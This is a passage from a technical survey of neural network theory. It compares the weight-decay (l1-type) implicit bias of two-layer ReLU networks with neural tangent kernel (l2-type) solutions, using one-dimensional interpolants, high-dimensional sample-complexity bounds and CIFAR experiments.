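No other interpolant has a lower norm. To fit the labels, a curve must have a slope of −2 or less somewhere between the first two inputs, 2 or more between the next two, and −2 or less between the last two, so its slope changes by at least 4 + 4 = 8 in total. Savarese and colleagues prove that connecting neighboring points with straight lines is optimal for every one-dimensional dataset, given suitable slopes beyond the outermost points. When β is positive, some optimal function is still piecewise linear with kinks only at training inputs, but it no longer fits the labels exactly.

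### The training problem as a lasso

*Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2020) reaches the same result through the dual problem, which requires that no possible neuron correlates too strongly with a list of numbers r. For a neuron with its kink at u, this correlation is Σᵢ rᵢ max(xᵢ − u, 0), or the same sum with u − xᵢ in place of xᵢ − u. While u moves between two neighbouring training inputs, the neuron stays on for the same examples, so the correlation is a linear function of u. It is therefore most extreme at one of the two inputs, so it is enough to check neurons with kinks at the training inputs.

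This leaves only 2n candidate neurons, whose outputs one can compute before training. The training problem becomes a lasso: minimise

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + β Σⱼ (|pⱼ| + |qⱼ|)

with

f(x) = c + Σⱼ [pⱼ max(x − xⱼ, 0) + qⱼ max(xⱼ − x, 0)].

The constant c carries no penalty, because a neuron with a tiny weight and a huge bias can approximate it while adding almost nothing to the penalty. The general convex program needs a group norm because each block holds several penalised numbers. Here only one number per neuron is penalised, so the l1 norm is enough.

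On the five points, as β shrinks to zero, one solution is

f(x) = −1 + 2 max(−1 − x, 0) + 2 max(x + 1, 0) − 2 max(x, 0) − 2 max(x − 1, 0).

The absolute values of the output weights add up to 8, as expected. *Revealing the Structure of Deep Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (2020) extends the linear-spline result to deeper ReLU networks.

### Many curves have the same norm

Joining the dots is optimal, but it is not the only optimum. The function

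f(x) = −1 + 2 max(−1 − x, 0) + 2 max(x + 1, 0) − 4 max(x − ½, 0)

also fits all five labels. It bends only twice, at −1 and at 0.5, where it peaks at 2. Its slope changes by 4 each time, so the total is again 8.

Between 0 and 1, an optimal curve may take any concave shape from the flat line at height 1 up to this peak, so minimum-norm networks can predict anything from 1 to 2 at x = 0.5. The parabola 1 + 2x − 2x² is one example, although a finite network can only approximate it with many small bends. Outside this interval, all the optimal curves are the same.

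The lasso gives the right minimum but misses most of these functions, since its kinks can only lie at training inputs. Ergen and Pilanci explain the ties with the dual variable, which for these data is proportional to (1, −3, 2, 1, −1). A neuron that switches on between 0 and 1 is on for the last two examples, whose dual entries, 1 and −1, sum to zero. Moving the neuron's kink within that interval therefore doesn't change its correlation with the dual variable, so every position there is equally good.

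Different functions can still be optimal when β is positive. At β = 0.1, every optimal network outputs 0.9, −0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and −0.9 at the training inputs, but the output at 0.5 can be anywhere between 0.85 and 1.55. Savarese and colleagues saw this in practice when they fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 neurons. Both networks reached the minimum norm of 4.35, but they produced different curves.

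### Penalising the biases

Many users apply weight decay to the biases too, and this seemingly small change matters. A neuron with |w| = 1 and its kink at u has a bias of size |u|, so its input weights and bias together have length √(1 + u²). Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, show that the norm becomes

∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx

if the network also has a skip connection, which here means an unpenalised straight-line term added to its output.

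Bends farther from zero now carry a larger penalty. Joining the five dots gives a total penalty of 4√2 + 2 + 2√2, or about 10.49, while the function with two bends gives 4√2 + 4√1.25, or about 10.13. Because √(1 + u²) is convex in u, one bend of size 4 at 0.5 adds less to the total than a bend of size 2 at 0 and another at 1.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that the minimum-norm interpolant is unique for every dataset, and that it has the fewest kinks of any interpolant provided the line joining the data points doesn't keep bending the same way through six or more consecutive points. The function with two kinks is therefore the only minimiser for the five points. Data from a quadratic can contain such long runs, and they give an example with a long run where the minimum-norm interpolant does not have the fewest kinks.

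The proof of uniqueness relies on the free straight-line term, and the case without it is still open. The proof therefore doesn't cover the convex program derived earlier, which penalises the bias as the weight on a constant input of 1 but has no such term. Experiments suggest that the term may be needed only for the proof. Boursier and Flammarion trained networks of 200 neurons without a skip connection. When the penalty included the biases, the fitted function had two kinks, the fewest possible. When the penalty left them out, the kinks were scattered and part of the curve was almost smooth.

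### The kernel side: squared curvature

Now fix the kinks at their random starting positions and train only the output weights, starting from zero. Gradient descent then finds the interpolant with the smallest Σⱼ aⱼ². If the kinks are evenly spaced with a small gap h, the neuron at u changes the slope by about f″(u)h. Adding over neurons gives

Σⱼ |aⱼ| ≈ ∫ |f″(x)| dx and Σⱼ aⱼ² ≈ h ∫ f″(x)² dx.

The same hinges therefore lead to different curves under the two norms. Replacing one bend of size 4 with 100 neighbouring bends of size 0.04 leaves the sum of absolute values at 4 but reduces the sum of squares from 16 to 0.16, so minimising the l2 norm spreads the bending as thinly as the data allow.

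The interpolant with the smallest ∫ f″(x)² dx is the natural cubic spline. It is a cubic polynomial between neighbouring points, its slope and curvature are continuous, and it continues as a straight line beyond the outermost points.

| Function | Value at 0.5 | Total change of slope | ∫ f″(x)² dx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined dots | 1 | 8 | infinite |
| Two bends | 2 | 8 | infinite |
| Natural cubic spline | 1.39 | 10.6 | 40.7 |

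Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, proved that training only the output layer gives a cubic spline when the starting biases are uniformly distributed. For other starting distributions, curvature costs more in some places than in others. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, write the penalty as

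∫ (f″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx,

where f₀ is the function at the start and ζ(x) is large where many neurons with large input weights have their kinks. They also correct a slip in the formula that Williams and colleagues give for this weighting. Strictly, the theorem applies after one has subtracted a suitable straight line from the labels, because f″ does not register straight lines.

Uniform starting weights give a constant ζ only if the biases range widely enough. If weights and biases are both uniform between −1 and 1, ζ is constant for inputs in that range and falls as 1/x⁴ outside it. The penalty on squared curvature is then 16 times as large at x = 2 as near zero. With standard normal weights and biases, the penalty grows as (1 + x²)², so it is 25 times as large at 2 as at 0.

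### When both layers train

Jin and Montúfar train all the weights and still get the spline. They start the output weights at a size of order 1/√m, with no factor in front of the network. This makes the gradients for the input weights so small that those weights hardly move, so the result is almost the same as training only the output layer. In their experiments, the gap between the trained network and the predicted curve shrank as 1/√m. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) also obtains a natural cubic spline, by starting with very large input weights and zero output weights. At intermediate starting scales, kinks gathered near the data points and the fit was close to straight lines joining those points.

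This result does not hold for the NTK derived earlier, where the network is scaled by 1/√m and both layers contribute equally. Williams and colleagues show that training the input weights adds a part to the kernel whose norm involves the first derivative of f instead of the second. Minimising ∫ f′(x)² dx alone would connect the data points with straight lines, so the full NTK gives a rougher curve than the spline.

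One can compute that curve for the five points. With standard normal weights and biases and an initial output of zero, the two-layer kernel becomes

K(x, x′) = [2(π − θ)(xx′ + 1) + |x − x′|] / (2π),

where θ is the difference between arctan x and arctan x′ in absolute value. The interpolant equals 1.16 at x = 0.5, between the joined dots and the spline. It even has sharp bends at the training inputs. At −1 its slope jumps by 3.1, compared with 4 for the joined dots, but unlike them it also curves between the inputs. The cubic spline therefore stands in for the kernel solution only when the output layer does nearly all the learning.

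Ergen and Pilanci argue that the NTK does not reproduce what finite networks learn. The kernel method minimises an l2 norm with a different set of features, so it need not return the lasso solution. They compared gradient descent, the NTK and their lasso on three one-dimensional datasets, and the NTK curves were smoother than the other two. On one dataset the NTK curve looked nearly piecewise linear, as one would expect from a kernel whose interpolants bend sharply at the data. The difference between the NTK and the other two methods is real, but plots of a few points can exaggerate or understate it.

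### Which curve predicts better

Williams and colleagues see no clear advantage for either norm when the input is one-dimensional. Which norm works better depends on the function that produced the labels.

For smooth targets, the natural cubic spline is much more accurate than joining the dots. If we sample the sine curve at nine evenly spaced points from 0 to π, the spline stays within 0.0001 of it, while the joined dots are off by up to 0.019. The larger error is a weakness of one particular minimiser more than of weight decay itself. The slope of the sine curve changes by 2 in total and that of the joined dots by 1.95, so smooth curves close to the sine also have nearly the smallest norm. Weight decay therefore allows these curves without selecting them.

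The ranking reverses if the target has a kink at a training input. For example, when max(x, 0) is sampled at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the joined dots have a single bend and match the target exactly. In this case, they are also the only minimum-norm interpolant when the biases are not penalized. The spline oscillates around the kink and is −0.08 at x = −0.5, where the target is zero.

Kinks between the training inputs are harder to recover. Suppose the function with two bends generated the five labels, so that the true value at 0.5 is 2. Penalising the biases gives exactly 2, the spline gives 1.39, and joining the dots gives 1. The spline is therefore closer than joining the dots, even though the target is piecewise linear. But if the target was flat between 0 and 1, the true value at 0.5 is 1, so penalising the biases is wrong by 1 and the spline by only 0.39.

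Both targets fit the five labels, so a preference for fewer kinks has to come from knowledge about the problem. Boursier and Flammarion believe sparsity helps networks generalise, but they acknowledge its benefit is unclear, because the usual bounds on the error at new inputs depend on the size of the weights, not the number of neurons.

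## How many examples each needs in high dimensions

In one dimension, neither norm gives better predictions overall. In high dimensions, every kernel method provably needs far more examples than the network that minimises the weight-decay objective for some targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. For other targets the network has no proven advantage, and the kernel's error is much better understood.

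### Two norms on the same neurons

Bach compares the two norms on the same set of neurons, so that nothing else differs. Take all ReLU neurons whose input weights u have length 1, and write a function as an average over them,

f(x) = average over u of p(u) max(x·u, 0),

where p(u) is the output weight of the neuron in direction u. The l1-type norm of f is the smallest possible average of |p(u)|. The l2-type norm is the smallest possible root mean square of p(u). The first extends the sum Σⱼ |aⱼ| that weight decay penalises in a finite network. The second is an RKHS norm, and its kernel is, up to a constant, the part of the NTK that comes from training the output weights.

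An average of absolute values never exceeds their root mean square, so the l1-type norm is never larger than the l2-type norm. To see how much the two norms can differ, we can approximate a single neuron by spreading its output weight evenly over all directions within 30° of the neuron's own.

| Input dimension | Share of directions within 30° | Average of \|p\| | Root mean square of p |
|---|---|---|---|
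| 3 | 6.7% | 1 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.028% | 1 | 59 |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 1 | 2,260 |

Other choices of p can give the same function, but none lowers the last column by more than a factor of √2. As the 30° angle shrinks towards zero, the mix approaches the single neuron, and the average of |p| stays at 1 while the root mean square grows without limit. A single neuron therefore has an l1-type norm of at most 1, but as Bach notes, it generally lies outside the RKHS.

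Training the input weights as well does not change this. On the unit sphere, the degree-k part of a ReLU neuron has a squared size of about k⁻⁴, and the full NTK norm multiplies it by about k^d. The sum of these products over even degrees diverges when d is 3 or more.

### From norms to numbers of examples

A function with a small l1-type norm cannot fit noise well. It is a weighted combination of neurons, so its correlation with random labels is at most its norm R times that of the best single neuron. For inputs of length at most 1, the best neuron's average correlation with standard normal noise is of order 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, calculate that 4R²/ε² examples keep the network's average correlation with noise below ε for all networks of norm R at once, whatever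 the width or input dimension.

The same bound covers functions of l2-type norm R, since their l1-type norm is no larger. The two methods differ in how large R must be to represent the target. If the target depends on x only through one projection w·x, its l1-type norm is that of a one-dimensional function and does not grow with d, whereas its l2-type norm can grow with d.

Bach uses this to bound the error at new inputs. The bounds fall at the following rates as n grows, ignoring logarithms and factors that do not depend on n.

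| Target | l1-type norm | l2-type norm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| A few ReLU neurons | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/(d+3)) |
| Function of s directions | n^(−1/(s+3)) | n^(−1/(d+3)) |
| Function of all d directions | n^(−1/(d+3)) | n^(−1/(d+3)) |

The last two rows assume only that the target has a limited slope. With d = 20, halving the bound n^(−1/(d+3)) takes 2²³ (about 8 million) times as many examples. With the l1-type norm, this factor falls to 32 if the target depends on two directions, and to 4 if the target consists of a few ReLU neurons. The user does not have to know the directions in advance.

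These are upper bounds, so the right-hand column does not prove that kernels do this badly. Liu and colleagues cite a similar lower bound from earlier work, which shows that over all targets with a bounded l1-type norm, the worst-case error of any kernel method falls no faster than n^(−1/d). For networks, they prove a rate of n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)) when d is at least 5. With d = 10, the exponents are 0.1 and 0.55, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many examples for the kernel and 3.6 times as many for the network.

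Their network result has a constant that grows as d², and its penalty uses the l1 length of each neuron's input weights instead of the ordinary length. The gap is also visible only in high dimensions. When they fitted a single ReLU neuron in three dimensions, the NTK and the convex program improved at about the same rate.

### A label that depends on two coordinates

A worst-case bound does not show whether any natural-looking problem is hard for the kernel. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues constructed a simple problem that is. The first two coordinates of each input are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), with equal probability. The label is +1 in the first two cases and −1 in the other two. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are random signs unrelated to the label.

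Four neurons are enough to reproduce the label exactly:

f(x) = max(x₁, 0) + max(−x₁, 0) − max(x₂, 0) − max(−x₂, 0) = |x₁| − |x₂|.

The group norm of this network is 4 in every dimension. Wei and colleagues train with the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, and very weak weight decay. They prove that the optimum is then the network with the largest margin for its weights, where the margin is the smallest value of y·f(x) on the training set. Because the four-neuron network has a margin of 1, the optimal network also has a large margin relative to its norm. The inputs have length √(d − 1), so the argument about fitting noise gives an error of order √(d/n), and a number of examples proportional to d is enough. (The formal theorem prints order d² for the network in one place, but its own error bound gives order d, as does the abstract.)

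All inputs have the same length, so the NTK depends only on the inner product x·x′. No single coordinate correlates with the label, so the linear part of the kernel is useless. The first useful part is the quadratic one, (x·x′)². To calculate how noisy it is, we can predict the label of a new input x by summing yᵢ(xᵢ·x)² over a training set with equally many labels of each sign.

1. The first two coordinates contribute −1, 0 or 1 to xᵢ·x. The square of this contribution is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they differ, so over n examples it adds about n/2 in favour of the right label.
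2. The other coordinates add a sum of d − 2 random signs to xᵢ·x. The square of that sum fluctuates by about √2·d for each example, and by about √(2n)·d over all of them.
3. The first effect exceeds the second when n is greater than 8d².

Wei and colleagues show that weighting the training examples by something other than their labels yᵢ does not help. If n is below a certain multiple of d², then with probability at least 1 − d⁻⁵ every function of the form Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ) misclassifies at least a fixed fraction of new inputs. No ridge penalty, stopping time or loss can help, since all of them lead to functions of this form. Changing the initial relative scale of the two layers does not help either.

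The kernel spreads its norm over about d²/2 products of coordinates, and with fewer than order d² examples it fits the labels with products of noise coordinates. The optimal network can set the weights on the noise coordinates close to zero. Wei and colleagues designed the distribution to show this difference, so the gap of a factor d is evidence that such problems exist, but little evidence of how common they are.

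### Which polynomials a kernel can fit

The d² count is one case of a more general limit. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) studied inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and kernels that depend only on the angle between two inputs. If n grows as a power of d with an exponent strictly between ℓ and ℓ+1, no such kernel method can do better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Kernel ridge regression reaches this limit with a penalty close to zero.

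This is because rotating the inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, so all of the roughly d^ℓ/ℓ! independent polynomials of degree ℓ have the same eigenvalue. The kernel therefore cannot learn one of them without enough examples to learn them all.

The theorem holds for each target, not just the worst one, so we can apply it to a single ReLU neuron, whose polynomial components have a simple form when d is large.

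| Number of examples | Highest degree | Share of the neuron's variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| d to d² | 1 | 27% |
| d² to d³ | 2 | 3.3% |
| d³ to d⁴ | 3 | 3.3% |
| d⁴ to d⁵ | 4 | 1.4% |

The third row shows no progress because a ReLU neuron has no cubic component. With 100 inputs, the kernel explains about 97% of the variance once it has well over 10,000 examples, then hardly improves until it has on the order of 100 million. So a kernel needs a very large number of examples to learn a single neuron only if the fit must be accurate.

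Adding layers to a fully connected network does not remove this limit. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that, at any depth, the network's NTK depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, provided the starting weights are independent and normally distributed. The NTK of a convolutional network depends on more than these, so the theorem does not apply to it.

They also examined the opposite case of unlimited examples and limited width. A network linearised in its input weights, with between d and d² neurons, can fit polynomials only up to degree 2. In simulations with d = 30 and d = 50, it predicted a sum of cubic polynomials no better than a constant. A two-layer network did much better when they pointed its input weights along the coordinate axes. They chose those weights knowing the target, so the test shows what the network can represent but not whether training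 would find those weights.

### A bound at the training inputs

None of these results uses the group lasso directly. Dwaraknath and colleagues prove a bound for the gated program itself. They assume that the labels come from a ReLU network with group norm S, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. Their objective is

(1/n) ‖Σᵢ DᵢXzᵢ − y‖² + λ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖, with λ = tσ|X|_F/n,

where |X|_F is the root of the sum of all squared entries of X and t is a number that the user picks. In terms of the earlier objective, this is β = tσ|X|_F/2. The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²/8), the mean squared difference between the fitted outputs and the true network's outputs on the training inputs is at most 2λS.

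The proof follows the usual argument for the lasso. Let ε be the vector of noise values. If β is at least ‖XᵀDᵢε‖ for every pattern i, then fitting the noise adds at least as much to the penalty as it removes from the error. Comparing the fitted network with the true one then leaves only terms proportional to S.

For inputs of length 1, the bound equals 2tσS/√n. If σ = 0.5, S = 2 and t = 6 (which gives a probability of about 98%), the bound is 12/√n, or 0.12 for 10,000 examples. Copying the noisy labels would give an error of σ² = 0.25, so the bound is informative only above about 2,300 examples.

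As stated, the theorem cannot hold for every dataset, because its failure probability does not depend on the number of patterns. Suppose the true network outputs zero everywhere. Then S = 0, the labels are pure noise, and the theorem would require the fitted outputs to be exactly zero. Let the inputs be 400 nearly identical, linearly independent vectors of length 1. Every subset of them is a possible pattern, including the subset with positive noise. For this pattern, ‖XᵀDᵢε‖ is about 0.4 × 400σ = 160σ, but β is only 60σ at t = 6, so the program fits the noise. Choosing t of order √(log P), where P is the number of patterns, fixes the argument. The correction is mild if d is fixed, because P then grows as a power of n, but in this example P is 2⁴⁰⁰, which makes the corrected bound useless.

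Even the corrected bound limits only the error on fresh labels for the training inputs, not the error on unseen inputs.

### Where the kernel is as good or better

The l1-type norm loses its advantage if the target depends on all directions, as the last row of Bach's rates shows: the rate is the same for both norms. The norms themselves are also equal when |p(u)| is the same for all directions, since its average then equals its root mean square. A sparse penalty has nothing to select in such a target, and the kernel solution only requires solving a system of linear equations.

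Li and colleagues review results showing that if the target has r square-integrable derivatives, a kernel of suitable smoothness reaches an error of order n^(−2r/(2r+d)) from n examples in fixed dimension d. No method, including neural networks, has a better worst-case rate over these functions.

Kernel theory is also more precise. Most results for norm-penalised networks are upper bounds, which may be far above the actual error. For kernel gradient flow, Li and colleagues give the error's order from above and below at every stopping time. If the kernel's j-th eigenvalue falls as j^(−b), and the target only just has a finite RKHS norm, the error is of order

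1/t + t^(1/b)/n,

as long as t is below n^b. (Time here refers to a loss averaged over examples.) The first term is the part of the target that training has not yet learned, and the second is the noise it has already fitted. The best stopping time balances them and gives an error of order n^(−b/(b+1)).

For the two-layer NTK on the unit sphere, b is d/(d − 1), so the best error is of order n^(−d/(2d−1)). With d = 10, the exponent is 0.53, close to the 0.55 that Liu and colleagues prove for networks. The two methods therefore learn the functions in their own spaces at roughly the same rate. The curse of dimensionality affects the kernel because, when d is large, its space contains so few of the functions one might want to learn.

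These rates assume that the network's initial output is zero. With standard random weights, the best error of a very wide network is of order n^(−3/(d+3)), however smooth the target is, according to a 2024 result by Chen and others that Li and colleagues cite. The network then has to learn the difference between the target and the random initial function, and the initial function is not smooth. For d = 10 the exponent drops to 0.23.

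### Fitting noisy labels exactly

Stopping early keeps the kernel from fitting all the noise. If training continues until it fits every label, the result depends on the dimension.

In fixed dimension, exact fitting usually fails. Li and colleagues collect results that include proofs of this for the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions and for a broad class of kernels that includes many smoothness-based ones. In one dimension, interpolation with the two-layer NTK is approximately linear interpolation between neighbouring points. At a fraction u of the way from one point to the next, the noise in the prediction therefore has variance ((1 − u)² + u²)σ². Averaged over u, this is ⅔σ², however many examples one adds. Letting weight decay shrink to zero does not solve the problem, since linear interpolation between neighbouring points is also one of the minimum-norm networks when the biases carry no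 penalty.

Haas and others found an exception in 2024. A kernel with an added narrow spike can interpolate noisy labels and still converge to the target, even at the best possible rate. The interpolant follows a smooth curve and jumps to each noisy label only in a tiny neighbourhood of its input, so the noise affects predictions at almost no new inputs.

In high dimensions, ordinary kernels can behave in much the same way. Li and colleagues report an exact result for inputs on a sphere when n grows as d^γ. With ℓ the whole part of γ, the error of the interpolant is of order

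d^ℓ/n + n/d^(ℓ+1) + d^(−(ℓ+1)s),

where s measures the smoothness of the target and s = 1 corresponds to a finite RKHS norm. The first term is small when there are many more examples than polynomials of degree ℓ, so that noise averages out in fitting them. The second is small when there are many more polynomials of degree ℓ + 1 than examples. The interpolant can then absorb the noise in a large number of high-degree components, each of which has little effect at a new input.

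Both conditions hold if γ is well away from a whole number. With d = 100 and s = 1, the first two terms are each 0.1 for 1,000 examples. For 10,000 examples, the first term is 1, so the error does not vanish. For 100,000, both terms are 0.1 again. More data can therefore make an interpolating kernel worse. In this setting, exact fitting is harmless if γ is not a whole number and s is positive. It can even be optimal for targets that are not too smooth, but a positive ridge penalty does better for smoother ones.

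### Optimal networks and trained ones

The kernel results describe a solution we can compute, but the advantages of the l1-type norm belong to the global optimum of the network's objective, which can be computationally hard to find. The main theorems of Liu and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues both assume a global minimum. Instead of searching for the neurons, one can draw them at random and apply an l1 penalty to their output weights, but Bach notes that this generally takes a number of neurons exponential in d. Random draws are unlikely to land near the few directions that matter, as the shrinking share of directions within 30° illustrates.

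A more recent approach drops the requirement of a global optimum. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, bound the error at local minima of the weight-decay objective. They use the same gradient features as the NTK but evaluate them at the trained weights. When the network is close to linear around those weights, its complexity is the effective dimension

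Σⱼ (μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ))²,

where μⱼ are the eigenvalues of the trained kernel and λ is the strength of weight decay, both for a loss averaged over examples. An eigenvalue far above λ counts as about 1 and one far below it as about 0. For instance, three eigenvalues of 1 and a thousand of 0.001 add up to an effective dimension of about 11 at λ = 0.01. In general, a correction for the curvature of the loss enters as well.

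The expected gap between the training error and the error on fresh labels is then of order √(effective dimension/n). This bound shrinks if training concentrates the kernel on a few directions, which cannot happen when the kernel is fixed at the start. For ReLU networks, Kharel and colleagues relate the effective dimension to the number of regions that contain data, where the same neurons are active throughout a region. Their bound, like the one for the group lasso, applies to new labels at the training inputs. It also requires the local minimum to respond regularly to small changes in the labels. They consider it an open problem to prove that training leads to few occupied regions, and for now they count the regions in experiments.

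## Whether trained networks behave like fixed kernels

Theorists designed the problems on which kernels provably need far more data than networks, so experiments are needed to test whether the kernel approximation describes the networks people train in practice. Most of these experiments use small images. In them, fully connected networks can come close to matching their kernels, but convolutional networks of ordinary width usually do not.

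### Exact kernels against finite networks

Early tests estimated the kernel from the gradients of a finite random network, which lowers its accuracy. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) found an algorithm that computes the exact NTK of a convolutional network. They tested it on CIFAR-10, 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The finite networks used for comparison had 1,024 channels, the convolutional counterpart of width, and were trained with squared error and without weight decay, data augmentation or batch normalisation. Some used pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the output layer. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

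| Layers | Network | Kernel | Network with pooling | Kernel with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

Arora and colleagues summarise this as a gap of 5 to 6 points in favour of the networks, but the gap varies a lot. The kernel does better in the shallow cases, although the comparison with the three-layer network without pooling is weak evidence because that network never fitted its training set. Without pooling, extra depth improves the network's score by almost 16 points but doesn't improve the kernel's.

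The networks' outputs were also multiplied by 0.05 to keep the initial function small. The weights then have to move about 20 times as far to fit the labels, by the scaling argument of Chizat and colleagues. This made the networks less lazy than expected from their width, which may explain some of the gap.

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) also varied the training method. They used 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons, and eight-layer convolutional networks with 512 channels. These are the test accuracies for networks with NTK scaling, rounded to whole per cent.

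| Architecture | Small steps, no weight decay | Weight decay, larger steps, early stopping | Average of 64 networks | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46 | 55 | 58 | 58 |
| Convolutional | 61 | 77 | 71 | 67 |
| Convolutional with pooling | 81 | 82 | 85 | 77 |

The averaged networks were trained with small steps and no weight decay. Averaging largely removes the random offset described earlier. For the fully connected network, averaging closes the whole 12-point gap, so the kernel predicts the accuracy of the averaged networks well.

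For the convolutional networks, the average scores higher than the kernel, so the random start cannot explain the difference. Without pooling, an average of linearised networks scores about 65%, close to the kernel's 67%. The ordinary networks' extra 6 points must therefore come from the part of training that the linearisation leaves out.

Weight decay, which is central to the convex account, makes a trained network behave less like a fixed kernel. In the convolutional network without pooling, weight decay alone raises accuracy by less than a percentage point, but weight decay and early stopping together raise it from 61% to 76%. Large steps also make the two behave differently, because above a critical step size, training the linearised network diverges, whereas the real network can move to a flatter part of the loss surface and continue training.

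Infinite width also removes a benefit of convolution. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so when the image shifts, the hidden features shift too. At infinite width, sharing the weights has no effect on the predictions of a network without pooling. Lee and colleagues shifted the test images and found that a wide convolutional network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one. A narrower convolutional network trained with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly.

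These gaps depend on image preparation. Whitening, which reduces correlations between pixels, raises the pooled kernel's accuracy from 77% to 83%, within 2 points of networks trained on whitened images. Data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies, favours the networks. With augmentation and the other training improvements, the networks reach 69%, 86% and 87%, while the kernels reach 62%, 71% and 84% even with whitening. The fully connected kernel therefore loses its advantage, although its augmentation was cruder. Its final prediction was the average of many kernel predictors, each fitted to a separate augmented copy of the data.

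In these tests, the kernel for training only the output layer scored 59%, 67% and 78%, as good as the full NTK or slightly better. Jacot and colleagues are right that the hidden layers learn collectively in the kernel regime, but that learning did not improve accuracy here.

### How the error falls with more data

Which of two methods has the lower error can depend on the dataset size. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) therefore measured how quickly the error falls as the number of examples n grows, in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. Their main task was telling dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They trained a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer, its infinite-width kernel, and the kernel of the finite network at random initialisation. All three used the same optimiser settings,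 and the error fell roughly as n^(−b).

| Model | b | Factor of extra data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 |
| Finite network's initial kernel | 0.185 | 42 |

The network's advantage therefore grows with the dataset, and it persisted under every change tested. The exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024. It was 0.262 with a learning rate ten times lower and 0.294 when every step used the full training set. Adding higher-order terms to the linearisation at the random start did not close the gap either.

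With 4,000 training images, widening the network first reduced its error and then raised it towards the kernel's. The effect was stronger on a second task, deciding whether the digit in a photograph of a house number is odd or even, where Vyas and colleagues trained on 1,000 images and tested widths up to 4,096 channels. On these tasks, very wide networks approach the kernel, as the theory predicts, but their error rises as they do so. Vyas and colleagues point out that the theory requires a width much larger than the number of examples, whereas the width of most practical networks is much smaller than the number of examples. They do not claim that the pattern holds for every dataset, and both of their main tasks have only two classes.

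A lack of data or computing power had partly limited the kernels' accuracy. In 2023, Adlam and others ran kernel regression on up to five million examples. By expanding the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold with augmented copies, they reached 91.2% accuracy, up from 77% for the first exact kernels. Ordinary convolutional networks exceed 95% on the same test.

### How far the kernel moves during training

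Accuracy is indirect evidence, since two different methods can score the same. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the kernel itself. They define the distance between two kernel matrices K and K′ as

1 − tr(KK′) / (|K| |K′|),

where tr(KK′) multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and |K| is the root of the sum of squared entries. The distance is 0 if one matrix is a multiple of the other. In the earlier one-neuron example, the kernel grew by a factor of 100, but this distance would be 0. It registers only changes in which inputs the kernel treats as similar.

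Most of their tests used ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The kernel changed rapidly during the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data), then kept changing slowly and steadily. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so the usual reductions in learning rate late in training did not cause it.

They then trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linearisation at that point, and trained the linearised model from there. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error that came from switching at the start. When they switched after 30 to 90 epochs, the linearised model matched a network trained normally for all 200. Even with very small steps, ordinary training beat the linearised model in the first few epochs, so large steps cannot explain the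 whole difference.

Vyas and colleagues disagree about the later phase, because on their tasks the kernel kept improving at a constant rate through most of training. The two experiments are not quite comparable, though. The linearised model of Fort and colleagues starts from the function that the network has already learned, so switching to it late in training gives good results even if the kernel adds little. Vyas and colleagues drop that function and fit the kernel from zero, which tests the kernel alone more cleanly.

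More recent measurements also show large departures from the initial kernel. The experiments described so far used squared error or compared networks over a limited training time. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) examines cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, with six training points on a circle and a fully connected network of width 2,000. At the random start, the kernel became more stable as the width rose from 200 to 2,000, but it diverged during training. A wider network delays this divergence but cannot prevent it, because cross-entropy approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit. The weights therefore have to keep growing too, and in a ReLU network the kernel grows with them.

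Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Reboot*, trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 neurons to store a single image by mapping pixel coordinates to colours. After 1,000 steps, its reconstruction of a photograph of a flower scored 32.1 decibels on a standard scale of image quality. The prediction from the network's fixed kernel for the same number of steps scored 18.9. The kernel's mean squared error was therefore about 20 times the network's, so the network learned the image much faster than its fixed kernel would. This result covers only one image, but Jacot and colleagues had also seen finite networks learn faster than their kernel limit.

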